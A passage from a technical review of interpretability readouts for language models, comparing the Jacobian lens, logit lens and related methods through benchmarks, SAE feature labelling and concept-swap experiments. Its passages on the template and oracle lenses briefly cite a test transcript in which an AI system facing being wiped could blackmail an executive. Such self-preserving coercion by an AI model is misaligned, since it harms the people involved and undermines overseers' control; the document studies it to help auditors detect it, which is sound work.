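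The most instructive result came from keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix, in an attempt to clean it up. This improved the J-lens's score, and it won at 7 of 11 layers, even though the matrix had lost nearly all the information it could provide about the prompt. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came first, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged largely to two of the dominant coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel had found in GPT-2.

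Tests with known intermediates are less likely to give a readout credit for filler. When the intermediate is a rare word such as "spider", a list of commas and articles gets no credit. The protection is weaker for common words such as "big". Counting how many different tokens rank first across unrelated prompts takes almost no effort and would have exposed the filler immediately.

A hidden state can also contain concepts that a readout misses. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, a J-lens aimed at the final state gave only punctuation throughout the first three loops. The average effect of those hidden states on the final state had faded at the boundaries between loops. With lenses aimed at nearer targets, changing the hidden state along a word's direction changed the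 model's output as expected for that word, so the earlier loops contained usable concepts.

### Patterns that hold in one model and not the next

Some methods rely on how logit-lens readouts change with depth. DoLa, a method for making models more factual, compares a token's probability at the final layer with its logit-lens probability at an earlier one and favours the tokens whose probability has grown by the largest factor. If "Toronto" goes from 0.2 to 0.4 as the capital of Canada while "Ottawa" goes from 0.01 to 0.3, DoLa picks Ottawa, because its probability has grown thirtyfold and Toronto's has only doubled. This works only if right answers tend to appear in later layers than wrong ones.

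*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the probability share of true answers from 0.41 to 0.52 in the original Llama 7B, which belongs to the family on which DoLa's inventors had reported results. Pythia 6.9B also improved, from 0.37 to 0.52. Scores for Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo didn't change, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46. On a separate test of factual accuracy, Pythia got slightly worse.

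Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to find a possible reason. In the models they examined, the correct and incorrect answers both had very low probabilities until a certain layer, where both rose sharply. For example, if Toronto and Ottawa both start at 0.001 and rise 400-fold and 300-fold respectively, the comparison still favors Toronto, the answer the model would have given anyway. But this pattern alone doesn't predict where DoLa will help, since Llama 7B and Pythia showed it too.

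A lens that has passed its tests on one model needs to be tested again on the next. Nanda recommends running tests with known intermediate steps on every newly fitted J-lens and reading some of the individual results, especially if a coding agent wrote the software. The prompts must be hard enough that the model needs an intermediate step, but easy enough that it can answer without writing that step down.

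## Comparisons with contextual activations as the reference

Tests with a known intermediate step show whether a lens can find a word researchers chose in advance. The lens still describes every hidden state with one fixed vector per token. Several methods instead compare a hidden state with hidden states the model produces on real text. These methods often give better descriptions, but some of the improvement comes from a better list of possible answers.

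### Nearest neighbours among captions

The largest comparison of this kind uses images. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, a small connector converts these vectors to the width of the residual stream, and a language model processes the results as if they were tokens. These "visual tokens" are not in the vocabulary, so it isn't obvious which words they resemble, if any.

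In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built an index by running 2.99 million captions of image regions through the language model. They stored the hidden states of the captions' tokens at eight layers, with at most 20 states per vocabulary token at each layer. They then computed the cosine similarity between a visual token's hidden state and every stored state, regardless of layer. The five closest states, with their captions, serve as the description of the visual token. For a patch of a church tower, one close match was the state at "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". The logit lens follows the same procedure but uses rows of the unembedding instead of stored states and the dot product instead of cosine similarity. The researchers also tried the rows of the input embedding as the reference.

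OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the results. It received the image with the patch outlined and the five words a method returned, without their captions. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word fitted the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases and agreed with GPT-5 on 84%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68.

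They tested 15 models. Nine combined one of three language models with one of three image encoders, and only the connector was new. The other six were publicly available vision-language models. Averaged over models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for the input embedding and 24% for the logit lens. In the nine custom models, the logit lens stayed below 25% in the lower layers, though it reached 60% to 80% in late layers of the models based on OLMo. A tuned lens, which the researchers fitted for four of the combinations, did not help:

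| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B + SigLIP | 7% | 9% | 62% |
| LLaMA3-8B + DINOv2 | 7% | 6% | 77% |
| Qwen2-7B + SigLIP | 11% | 7% | 74% |
| OLMo-7B + CLIP | 34% | 25% | 72% |

These differences are large, but the reference vectors may not explain all of them. LatentLens draws its answers from captions, so they tend to name visible things, and it joins fragments into whole words ("b", "elf" and "ry" become "belfry"). The logit lens draws from the whole vocabulary and often returns fragments, punctuation or unrelated Chinese tokens. Restricting the logit lens to words that appear in the captions would separate the effect of the vectors from the effect of the candidate words.

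The two methods also capture different information. When an image contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", which is a sensible guess at the next word but tells a reader little about what the patch shows. Some of the logit lens's failures may therefore be correct next-word predictions that the judge had no reason to accept.

A control experiment shows how lenient the judge's criterion is. Krojer and colleagues trained one connector solely to help the model answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. The judge still rated about 38% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, but the descriptions relied on a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of these may have been accurate, since the task was about position, but they would fit many patches. With a connector that had barely begun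 training on captions, the figure was 12%. The fully trained version of this model reached 72%, well above both, so most of its descriptions probably depend on what the image shows.

### What the image results leave open

Visual tokens entering the language model were most similar to text states from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. In Qwen2 with the SigLIP encoder, the closest text states came from layer 16 whatever the visual token's layer. Visual tokens also changed much less than text tokens as they passed through the frozen language models. Their cosine similarity to their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, whereas for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The image encoder and connector had apparently already done much of the processing that a language model's early layers do for text. This helps explain why the input embedding is a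 poor reference for visual tokens, even though they enter the model at the same point as text embeddings.

The results also have limited implications for text. Training a connector rewards the model for predicting the caption, not for predicting anything at the positions of the image patches. The hidden states at those positions therefore aren't trained to align with the unembedding, which makes them an especially hard case for the logit lens. The study didn't test the J-lens.

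It also did not look for intermediate concepts that the model uses but does not output. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the hidden state at the final "is" contains information about the current word, the grammar and the expected answer, and perhaps also about spiders. Cosine similarity compares all of this at once, so the nearest neighbours might be other occurrences of "is" in sentences about animals, even if a small "spider" component determined the answer. A search for neighbours works best when the concept of interest dominates the hidden state, as the content of an image patch seems to do in a visual token.

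The index also limits the possible answers. In a test on three models, 58% of visual tokens were still interpretable with only 0.1% of the stored states, compared with 67% with 1% and 72% with all of them. A small index can therefore give acceptable but less specific answers. Krojer and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the captions for 20 visual tokens over several rounds, keeping the versions whose hidden states were closest to the token's. This improved the best similarity for 17 of the 20 tokens and changed the top word for 7. For one patch, "beef" in a caption about a sign was replaced by "meats". The top word thus depends partly on which sentences the index contains. A nearest neighbour also needn't have any effect on what the model does, and Krojer and colleagues say they did not study whether these interpretations affect behaviour.

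### Hidden states from just before a word

LatentLens stores the hidden state *at* a word, while the template lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the state just *before* it. The Anthropic researchers had Claude write short passages for each of about 12,700 common words. Each passage leads up to the word and stops before using it, and the passages for one word vary in topic and style. For each word, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of its passages, subtracted the average over all the passages and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance. Stein's lemma links this method to the J-lens. The reference comes from activations but still represents readiness to say a word, so the template lens, like the logit lens, would plausibly return "potato" after "couch".

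The template lens is meant to read words that have no single token. In one transcript, an AI system due to be wiped could blackmail an executive over an affair. The J-lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens returned "blackmail". On a prompt with "photosynthesis" as its unspoken intermediate, the template lens ranked the whole word near the top, while the J-lens came no closer than "phot". An auditor scanning thousands of readouts for "blackmail" would miss the fragment "black", which has many innocent uses.

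The researchers then tested both lenses on 126 prompts whose intermediates were one to four tokens long. The J-lens found single-token intermediates well, but its success fell sharply as they got longer, and averaging its scores over their tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at all lengths. Its vectors also worked for intervention. When the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the template vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". The J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens did not produce this change.

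The template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, and it ranked a few words highly on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. The researchers removed these words from the list. In the final layer, the word the model went on to write appeared in the template lens's top ten only 67% of the time, even when the test included only words on the list. Each word requires a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

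### Building the list from the prompt

A fixed list is a serious limitation for phrases because there are far more phrases than words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* presents Concept Lens, which makes a new list for each prompt. One prompt asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", Llama-3.1-8B should first identify a black hole, but the J-lens showed only "black", in eighth place.

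Concept Lens gives the model the prompt again with tokens from the J-lens's list and has it complete each token into a phrase. It then inserts each candidate phrase into a fixed text with an instruction to remember the phrase, followed by the statement that Paris is the capital of France. Any trace of the phrase in the hidden states over that unrelated statement should reflect the phrase as a whole. Concept Lens subtracts the usual hidden state at each position, takes a weighted average, and uses the J-lens matrix to compare the result with the original hidden state. "Black hole" ranked first among the candidate phrases.

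The test used 2,400 prompts with intermediates of two to four tokens. Concept Lens put the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time, averaged over five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The template lens did so 21.7% of the time, even with a list enlarged to 38,400 entries. Concept Lens reached 54.5% when used with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens meant to work better in early layers.

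Concept Lens with the J-lens outperforms the template lens mostly because its lists include more of the target phrases. It proposed 43.5% of them on average, while the template lens's fixed list contained 25.7%. Each method ranked a target in the top ten about 84% of the time if the target was on its list. When the researchers added the target phrase to every list, the top-ten rates rose to 89% for Concept Lens and 74% for the template lens. So Concept Lens's scoring also seems better, at least for phrases that a fixed list tends to omit.

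The models can see the prompt when they propose phrases. Given the right first token, they completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time, but they might have done so by solving the puzzle afresh. The score is supposed to keep such guesses from passing as readouts, since it ignores how probable the model considered the phrase. When the researchers tested this by keeping the candidates fixed and replacing only the hidden state with one from a paired prompt, the ranking shifted towards the other prompt's concept. In a separate example, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when a remark was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same words were sincere.

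They also tested the method on words whose J-lens vectors were known. They split single-token words into fragments, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and compared the resulting vectors with the J-lens vectors of 500 whole words. The original word was the closest match at least 98% of the time in every model. The J-lens vector of the first fragment, or the average over both fragments, matched the original word at most 67% of the time. This agrees with Busigin and Pinter's finding that models assemble split words. However, the researchers had chosen the position weights to maximize agreement with the J-lens vectors of 300 other words. The test therefore shows that the method can reproduce J-lens vectors for new words, but not that those vectors are correct.

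### Two labels for one feature

Researchers face the same choice of reference when they name the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$a_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i.$$

The encoder vector $e_i$ determines how active feature $i$ is, and the decoder vector $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the sum. The function $\sigma$ keeps most activations $a_i$ at zero. Training produces thousands or millions of unnamed features.

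An input-side label describes the texts on which $a_i$ is largest. An output-side label usually comes from applying the logit lens to $d_i$ and listing the tokens with the highest $w_v \cdot d_i$. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a feature labeled "food" because its top tokens are "Food" and "food". The first label depends on the vector used to measure $a_i$ and the second on $d_i$, the vector the feature adds, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

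*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for which the two labels differ and both are right. The feature is most active on sentences about business and financial competition, which suggests the label "competition", but amplifying it makes the model write about war, which suggests the label "war". Together, the labels suggest that the feature promotes "war" in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". An auditor who found "war" in a vocabulary readout of this feature could easily misunderstand a passage about supermarket prices.

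Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the two kinds of label separately. To test the input side, a language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. To test the output side, they amplified the feature in the model being studied while it wrote text, did the same with two random features, and had a judge model pick the set of texts that matched the label. Guessing would succeed about half the time on the first test and a third of the time on the second.

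On individual neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, labels from activating texts passed the input test 86% of the time and labels from the logit lens 71%. The order reversed on the output test, where labels from activating texts passed 49% of the time and logit-lens labels 57% for residual-stream features of Gemma-2 2B. A third kind of label, based on the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature, passed 55% of the time. Both kinds of output-based label therefore failed more than 40% of the time, even on the test that should favor them. Combining evidence from activating texts with output-based evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

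Output-side labels also helped with features that appear "dead" because no text in a researcher's collection activates them. The logit lens requires no texts, so it can still suggest labels for these features. In Gemma-2, the researchers used such labels to find inputs that activated some of them.

### When output tokens describe the input

Calling the logit-lens label "output-side" assumes that the feature makes the model write the listed tokens. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested this assumption in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took the top 20 logit-lens tokens for each feature and computed two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens.

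Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third it was the other way round. A feature at layer 8 had variants of "primary" as its top tokens. It was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the preceding word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had "hair" and its variants as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it moderately, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

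The logit lens gives each of these features a sensible label, but "primary" is what the model has just read, whereas "hair" is what it will tend to write. The list of tokens doesn't show whether a label describes the model's input or its output, although the feature's layer offers a clue. The "primary" feature's direct effect on the output scores favours "primary", but through later layers it leads the model to produce "school".

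Both scores were low in the middle layers, which shows that the logit-lens tokens of features there are a poor guide both to what activates the features and to what they make the model say. The features may still be meaningful. They may activate on varied wording and affect the output only indirectly, which would make both scores low.

The output score helped in choosing features for steering a model. On the AxBench steering benchmark, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Instructing the model in the prompt instead scored about 1.07 at both layers.

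The J-lens includes indirect effects, so it might label middle-layer features better. The Anthropic researchers applied it to the decoder vectors of SAE features and measured how strongly each vector favoured a few tokens over the rest. If $s_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ over a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the measure is the excess kurtosis

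$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v \left(\frac{s_v - m}{s}\right)^4 - 3.$$

The value of $\kappa$ is zero for a bell curve and large when a few tokens stand far above the others. One feature had a $\kappa$ of 20.9, and its top tokens were "limit" in several forms and languages. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model was not about to write "limit". Its two labels agree well, even though the word doesn't appear in the texts.

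Most features had a low $\kappa$, including one for the variable in a loop that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. The texts that activated these two features made their functions clear, but their top J-lens tokens were unrelated. Excluding features that mainly promote the next token, those with sharply peaked scores made up at most about 15% of the dictionary at any layer. SAEs are an imperfect way to divide up a hidden state, so this figure is not a direct estimate of how much a model represents in words. But anyone who labels features with the J-lens alone will get irrelevant words for many features that have a clear meaning in context.

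Newer methods use more of a feature's connections. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) read both the encoder and decoder vectors to find the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes. Their method also includes effects that pass through later parts of the model, and it gives coherent tokens for some features that the logit lens leaves uninterpretable. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also compares the decoder vector with the next layer's attention weights. This could help with features that mainly direct attention, since they need not favour any output token.

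Some researchers now give a labelling model both activating texts and logit-lens tokens. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) does this and also allows the answer "Uninterpretable". Its instructions tell the model to expect surface features in shallow layers, abstract ones in middle layers and output-related ones in deep layers. That guidance roughly fits Arad and colleagues' results for shallow and deep layers, but it could also bias the labels towards the expected pattern, for example by making those for middle layers more abstract.

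### Letting the model describe a hidden state

Patchscopes, introduced in 2024, uses neither a list of tokens nor an index of texts. It takes a hidden state from one run of a model and inserts it into another run at the position to be described, such as "x" in the prompt "Tell me about x". The model then generates ordinary sentences, which can describe a phrase or a relation between concepts.

The drawback is that the model may add information that isn't in the hidden state. Suppose the original text mentions a blue banana and the inserted hidden state carries both ideas. Because the model was trained on many descriptions of yellow bananas, it might describe this one as yellow too. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, later work on Patchscopes found errors of this kind, in which familiar word associations override the information in the hidden state. Readers can't tell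 from a fluent answer which parts came from the hidden state and which came from the model's general knowledge.

Methods that train a separate model to write the description have a similar problem. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that generates text for any direction in the residual stream. One hand-picked example starts from a sentence about letters that stopped coming after a telegram, and a woman who kept a ration book in a drawer. The sentence implies a war without mentioning one. All eight generated texts named the war, and the J-lens did not. But the generated text shown also includes a coat in a closet and tea that went cold, neither of which is in the original. A reader who knows the original sentence can tell that "war" is the important part, but an auditor who had only the generated text would have to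 work out which details to believe.

The Anthropic researchers tried to limit such additions with what they call an oracle lens. A trained model proposes phrases, a second model turns each phrase into a template vector, and the proposer is rewarded when a sum of these vectors comes close to the original hidden state. The second model stays fixed during this stage, so training can't produce a private code in which phrases stand for things they don't mean. In the blackmail transcript, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" at the sign-off of an email, where the J-lens had shown only "black". On average, though, its phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance of the whitened hidden states. Requiring a phrase to help reconstruct the hidden state makes invented details less likely, but a plausible one can still appear if its template vector resembles the right one.

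## Interventions that test which directions the model uses

A description of a hidden state can be accurate even if the model doesn't use what it describes, so showing that the model uses it requires interventions. Most interventions on J-lens vectors come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and most of its experiments swap one concept for another. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write that doing this in a brain "remains a dream for neuroscientists" in their contribution to a set of invited reviews, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

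### The coordinate swap

Take the prompt about the animal that spins webs. Let $v_s$ be the J-lens vector for "spider" and $v_t$ the one for "ant", and make them the columns of a matrix $V$. The swap starts by finding the mixture of the two vectors that comes closest to the hidden state $h$. The amounts in this mixture are the coordinates $c = (c_s, c_t) = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. If $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates, the new hidden state is

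$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c) = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

Whatever part of $h$ is perpendicular to both vectors stays as it was.

Suppose $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.3, 0.4, 7)$. Then $h = 3v_s + 0.5v_t + (0, 0, 7)$. The swap exchanges the coefficients 3 and 0.5, which gives $0.5v_s + 3v_t + (0, 0, 7) = (2.3, 2.4, 7)$. The score for "spider" falls from 3.3 to 2.3, and the score for "ant" rises from 2.3 to 3.3. The third coordinate, by far the largest, doesn't change.

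The right-hand form of the equation shows that the swap changes almost nothing if the hidden state contains about as much "ant" as "spider", so a swap may fail because the source concept's vector was barely active. It also shows that the swap adds J-lens vectors to the hidden state, although they were originally meant to measure it. For a step of a given length, moving along the J-lens vector for "ant" raises the J-lens score of "ant" more than moving in any other direction. Some effect on whether the model says "ant" is therefore built into the method, but an effect on whether it says "6" is not.

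The Anthropic researchers usually made the swap at every token position and across a band of middle layers. According to Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool for trying the method on open models, smaller models are easy to push too far, and swaps in them needed fewer layers.

### Changing the intermediate step

The Anthropic researchers tested 50 two-hop prompts, in which the model has to find an unspoken intermediate and then a fact about it. They replaced each intermediate with a random concept of the same kind and counted a success if the right answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. J-lens vectors did better than logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors in all three models. On multihop prompts, removing the intermediate's J-lens vector also changed the output distribution,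 measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens vector.

Some of the swaps are hard to explain as a push towards one output word. The model completed a couplet about a soldier marching into the night with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. In another prompt, the model was given a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told that the last result had made it happy or sad. It then had to choose again. The readout contained "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one, and exchanging these concepts reversed the choice in both cases. Nanda finds the A/B result particularly compelling because the readout came from a full stop, where a model that was only predicting the next token would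 not need to represent a strategy.

Factual prompts leave more room for other explanations. The J-lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" would then also replace a little "8" with "6", and the model could answer 6 without retrieving how many legs an ant has. If so, the swap would be a weak version of swapping the answers directly, and both swaps should work at the same depth. The researchers tested both over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. In the trials that succeeded, swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

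Nanda uses the same comparison to argue against the idea that a model combines a general "Frenchness" with a signal that the answer should be a capital. If "France" and "Paris" were both just forms of Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well. But in the layers before the answer appeared, swapping the intermediate (such as "France") was much more effective. In Nanda's own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better, so the simpler explanations remain possible for that model.

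Arithmetic allows a sharper test, because the same number can replace two different intermediates. For the sum $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, Sonnet 4.5 computes 21 and then 42 before reaching 49. If 63 replaces 21, the answer should become $63 \times 2 + 7 = 133$. If 63 replaces 42, it should become $63 + 7 = 70$. Each swap raised the matching answer from a negligible probability to the top prediction. A single answer encoded in the vector for "63" can't explain both results, so later layers must have used the number differently depending on which intermediate it replaced. The readout also contained "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is $21 \times 3 + 7$.

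For the same sum in Opus 4.5, the researchers checked the timing without using the J-lens. They averaged hidden states over many prompts where the first step gave 21 and over many where it gave another number, then added the difference to the hidden state at a single layer. This changed the answer only when they did it around 71% of the way through the network. The corresponding change to 42 worked at around 79%, and the change to 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens had first shown the three numbers at the same depths. Nanda considers this strong corroboration because it rules out many ways the J-lens result could be spurious. The test supports the claim about *when* the model uses each number, but it doesn't show which part of the representation the model uses, because an average difference includes both the part that J-lens vectors capture and everything else.

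### Concepts that would not swap

To test whether one vector can serve many purposes, the researchers wrote prompts that asked for different facts about the same item, such as the capital, language and continent of France. They made 192 swaps across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The right new answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials. All the number-word swaps failed, and in most failures the model gave the original answer.

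One possible reason is that, in the swap equation, the size of the change depends on $c_s - c_t$. The researchers found that success depended on how strongly the source concept was present beforehand, measured by the cosine between its J-lens vector and the hidden state. That cosine was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model may handle small whole numbers without using the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for "three" or "five", and the swaps can't distinguish these possibilities.

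In the sum above, swapping numbers that the model read in the prompt also had different effects from swapping numbers it computed. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, and swapping 7 made the expected answer more likely, but it still didn't rank first. The model must have used 4 and 17 to reach 21, so the failed swaps don't prove that it ignored them.

### Splitting a concept vector in two

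A successful swap shows that a J-lens vector can change an answer, but another direction for the same concept might work equally well. To find out, the researchers used a greedy search to approximate each activation-based concept vector as a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. This sum, called the J-space component, accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance.

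They then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item of a given kind, such as a sport, and to name it. When they swapped the J-lens vectors of "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby" instead of "Soccer". They repeated such swaps using only the J-space components of the concept vectors, and again using only the remainders.

A similar experiment used 90 two-hop prompts. For each unspoken intermediate answer, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average across all the intermediate answers and fitted the result with 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance.

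| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-hop prompts: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Part of the contrast in the naming task follows from the method. The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is the direction that most increases the average first-order score of "Rugby", and the swap counts as a success if the model answers "Rugby". A close fit also leaves a remainder nearly perpendicular to the J-lens vectors in the sum. If the vector for "Rugby" is among them, the remainder has a J-lens score of about zero for that word, so we would expect swapping the remainder to do badly. The experiment could still have come out differently, because the J-lens averages the effects of tiny changes over ordinary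 text, while the swap makes a large change in one particular kind of prompt. The result shows that the average predicts the swap's effect well here and that the remainder has no strong separate effect on the model's report.

The comparison in the naming task also depends on scale, because the researchers gave all the changes the same length. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%. Making them equal therefore strengthens the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the remainder. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added one of the components to the prompt's hidden states, and asked what it noticed. Adding the remainder led to few correct reports, even at several times the strength that worked best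 for the J-space component.

The two-hop result does not follow from the definition of the lens. Suppose the prompt hints at China and asks for its capital. After a swap to France, the trial succeeds only if the model outputs "Paris". The definition of the J-lens vector for "France" does not guarantee that the model will look up a capital when the prompt asks for a capital and a language when it asks for a language. Disruption alone would not produce the right answer for the new country either, though changes along J-lens vectors might be more disruptive than other changes. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified these vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions.

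As the earlier covariance example showed, a direction's share of variance is a poor guide to its importance to the model, so a component with a tenth of the variance can have most of the effect. The remainder's success rate of 28% is harder to interpret. It fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer. They conclude that later layers recover the new country from the remainder and write it into the J-space, where it affects the answer. But holding those coordinates fixed also keeps supplying the old country, so the result shows that the J-space component prevails when the two parts disagree. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the remainder when they agree. The swaps also leave unchanged anything that China and France have in common, such as being countries, and the model might need that too.

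### "Spanish" in every readout, but not in every answer

In the experiment with eight Spanish passages, the concept "Spanish" was clearly present in all four tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it. When the researchers replaced it with the concept of another language, nearly all answers to direct questions about the language changed, and so did answers that the model had to infer from the language. With "French" in place of "Spanish", the greeting changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc, and the famous author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.

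After the swap, the model's continuations stayed in Spanish. It also detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage, although the swap should have made the surrounding language seem French too. An overseer who saw "Spanish" in the readout during these tasks could correctly conclude that the concept was present, but not that the output depended on what the readout had found. Dehaene and colleagues connect this result with their theory of human consciousness, which predicts that such a change would affect deliberate tasks but not routine ones.

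The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question. While continuing the text, the model could still attend to the passage, where the hidden states had not changed. The result shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the "Spanish" direction at the question, but it might still depend on that direction within the passage. Making the same swap at every position would settle this.

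### A line length that never appears

In the opposite case, the model uses a quantity that the readout doesn't show. The researchers gave the model a passage with line breaks at a regular width. When the model continued the text, it broke lines at about the right column, so it must have had some measure of their length. Yet no number appeared among the top three J-lens words at any position in the prompt.

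When the researchers instead asked how long the lines were, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the model answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote a number. The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, at all positions. The first answer changed to 65 and the second to "S", but the line breaks did not move. The pattern was the same across eleven passages.

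The unchanged line breaks are only weak evidence that line breaking doesn't use the number directions. If those directions are almost inactive while the model continues the text, both coordinates are close to zero and swapping them changes very little. Adding a fixed amount of the "sixty" vector would better test whether line breaking responds to that direction at all. Even without that test, the model breaks its lines correctly while the readout shows no number, so a model can keep track of something that doesn't appear in the readout.

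The same pattern appeared with grammar. The model predicted a suitable adjective as the next word, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When the researchers asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same text. A readout can therefore depend on the question the model is answering, even when the text and the information the model needs are the same.

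### Removing a word to make the model say it

One ablation result is not what the definition of the J-lens would suggest. The researchers wrote prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a country *not* described, and kept the 63 prompts on which it reliably did both. They then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept, "France" in this example, from the hidden states.

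Removing the "France" vector in layers 75% to 92% of the way through the network made "France" less likely as an answer to both questions, as expected of a direction that promotes the word. Removing it at 38% to 54% hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid that answer, even though the direction promotes the word on average. Removing the vector for another country had a much smaller effect. The earlier layers apparently use "France" as information about what to avoid, so an auditor who finds a word in a readout can't infer that the model is inclined to say it.

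### Removing ten directions at a time

The experiments so far changed one chosen concept or a few. To see what depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position over a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking its output. Accuracy on two-hop prompts fell to near zero when the band was wide. The same removal usually changed next-token predictions much less on ordinary text.

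In tests on fourteen tasks after the ablation, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment and grammar, and find answers in a text. It did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at decoding ciphers, completing analogies, summarizing, translating and writing sonnets. On school mathematics problems, the ablation hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, possibly because written steps can replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its hidden states.

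The researchers call the tasks that survive "automatic" and those that suffer "flexible", but one result doesn't fit this division. They list one-step factual recall as automatic, yet TriviaQA, which largely tests factual recall, was among the tasks that suffered. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of an automatic task, but this would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. Overseers would need a way to tell in advance which kinds of misbehaviour the J-lens could miss, and the researchers say they don't have one.

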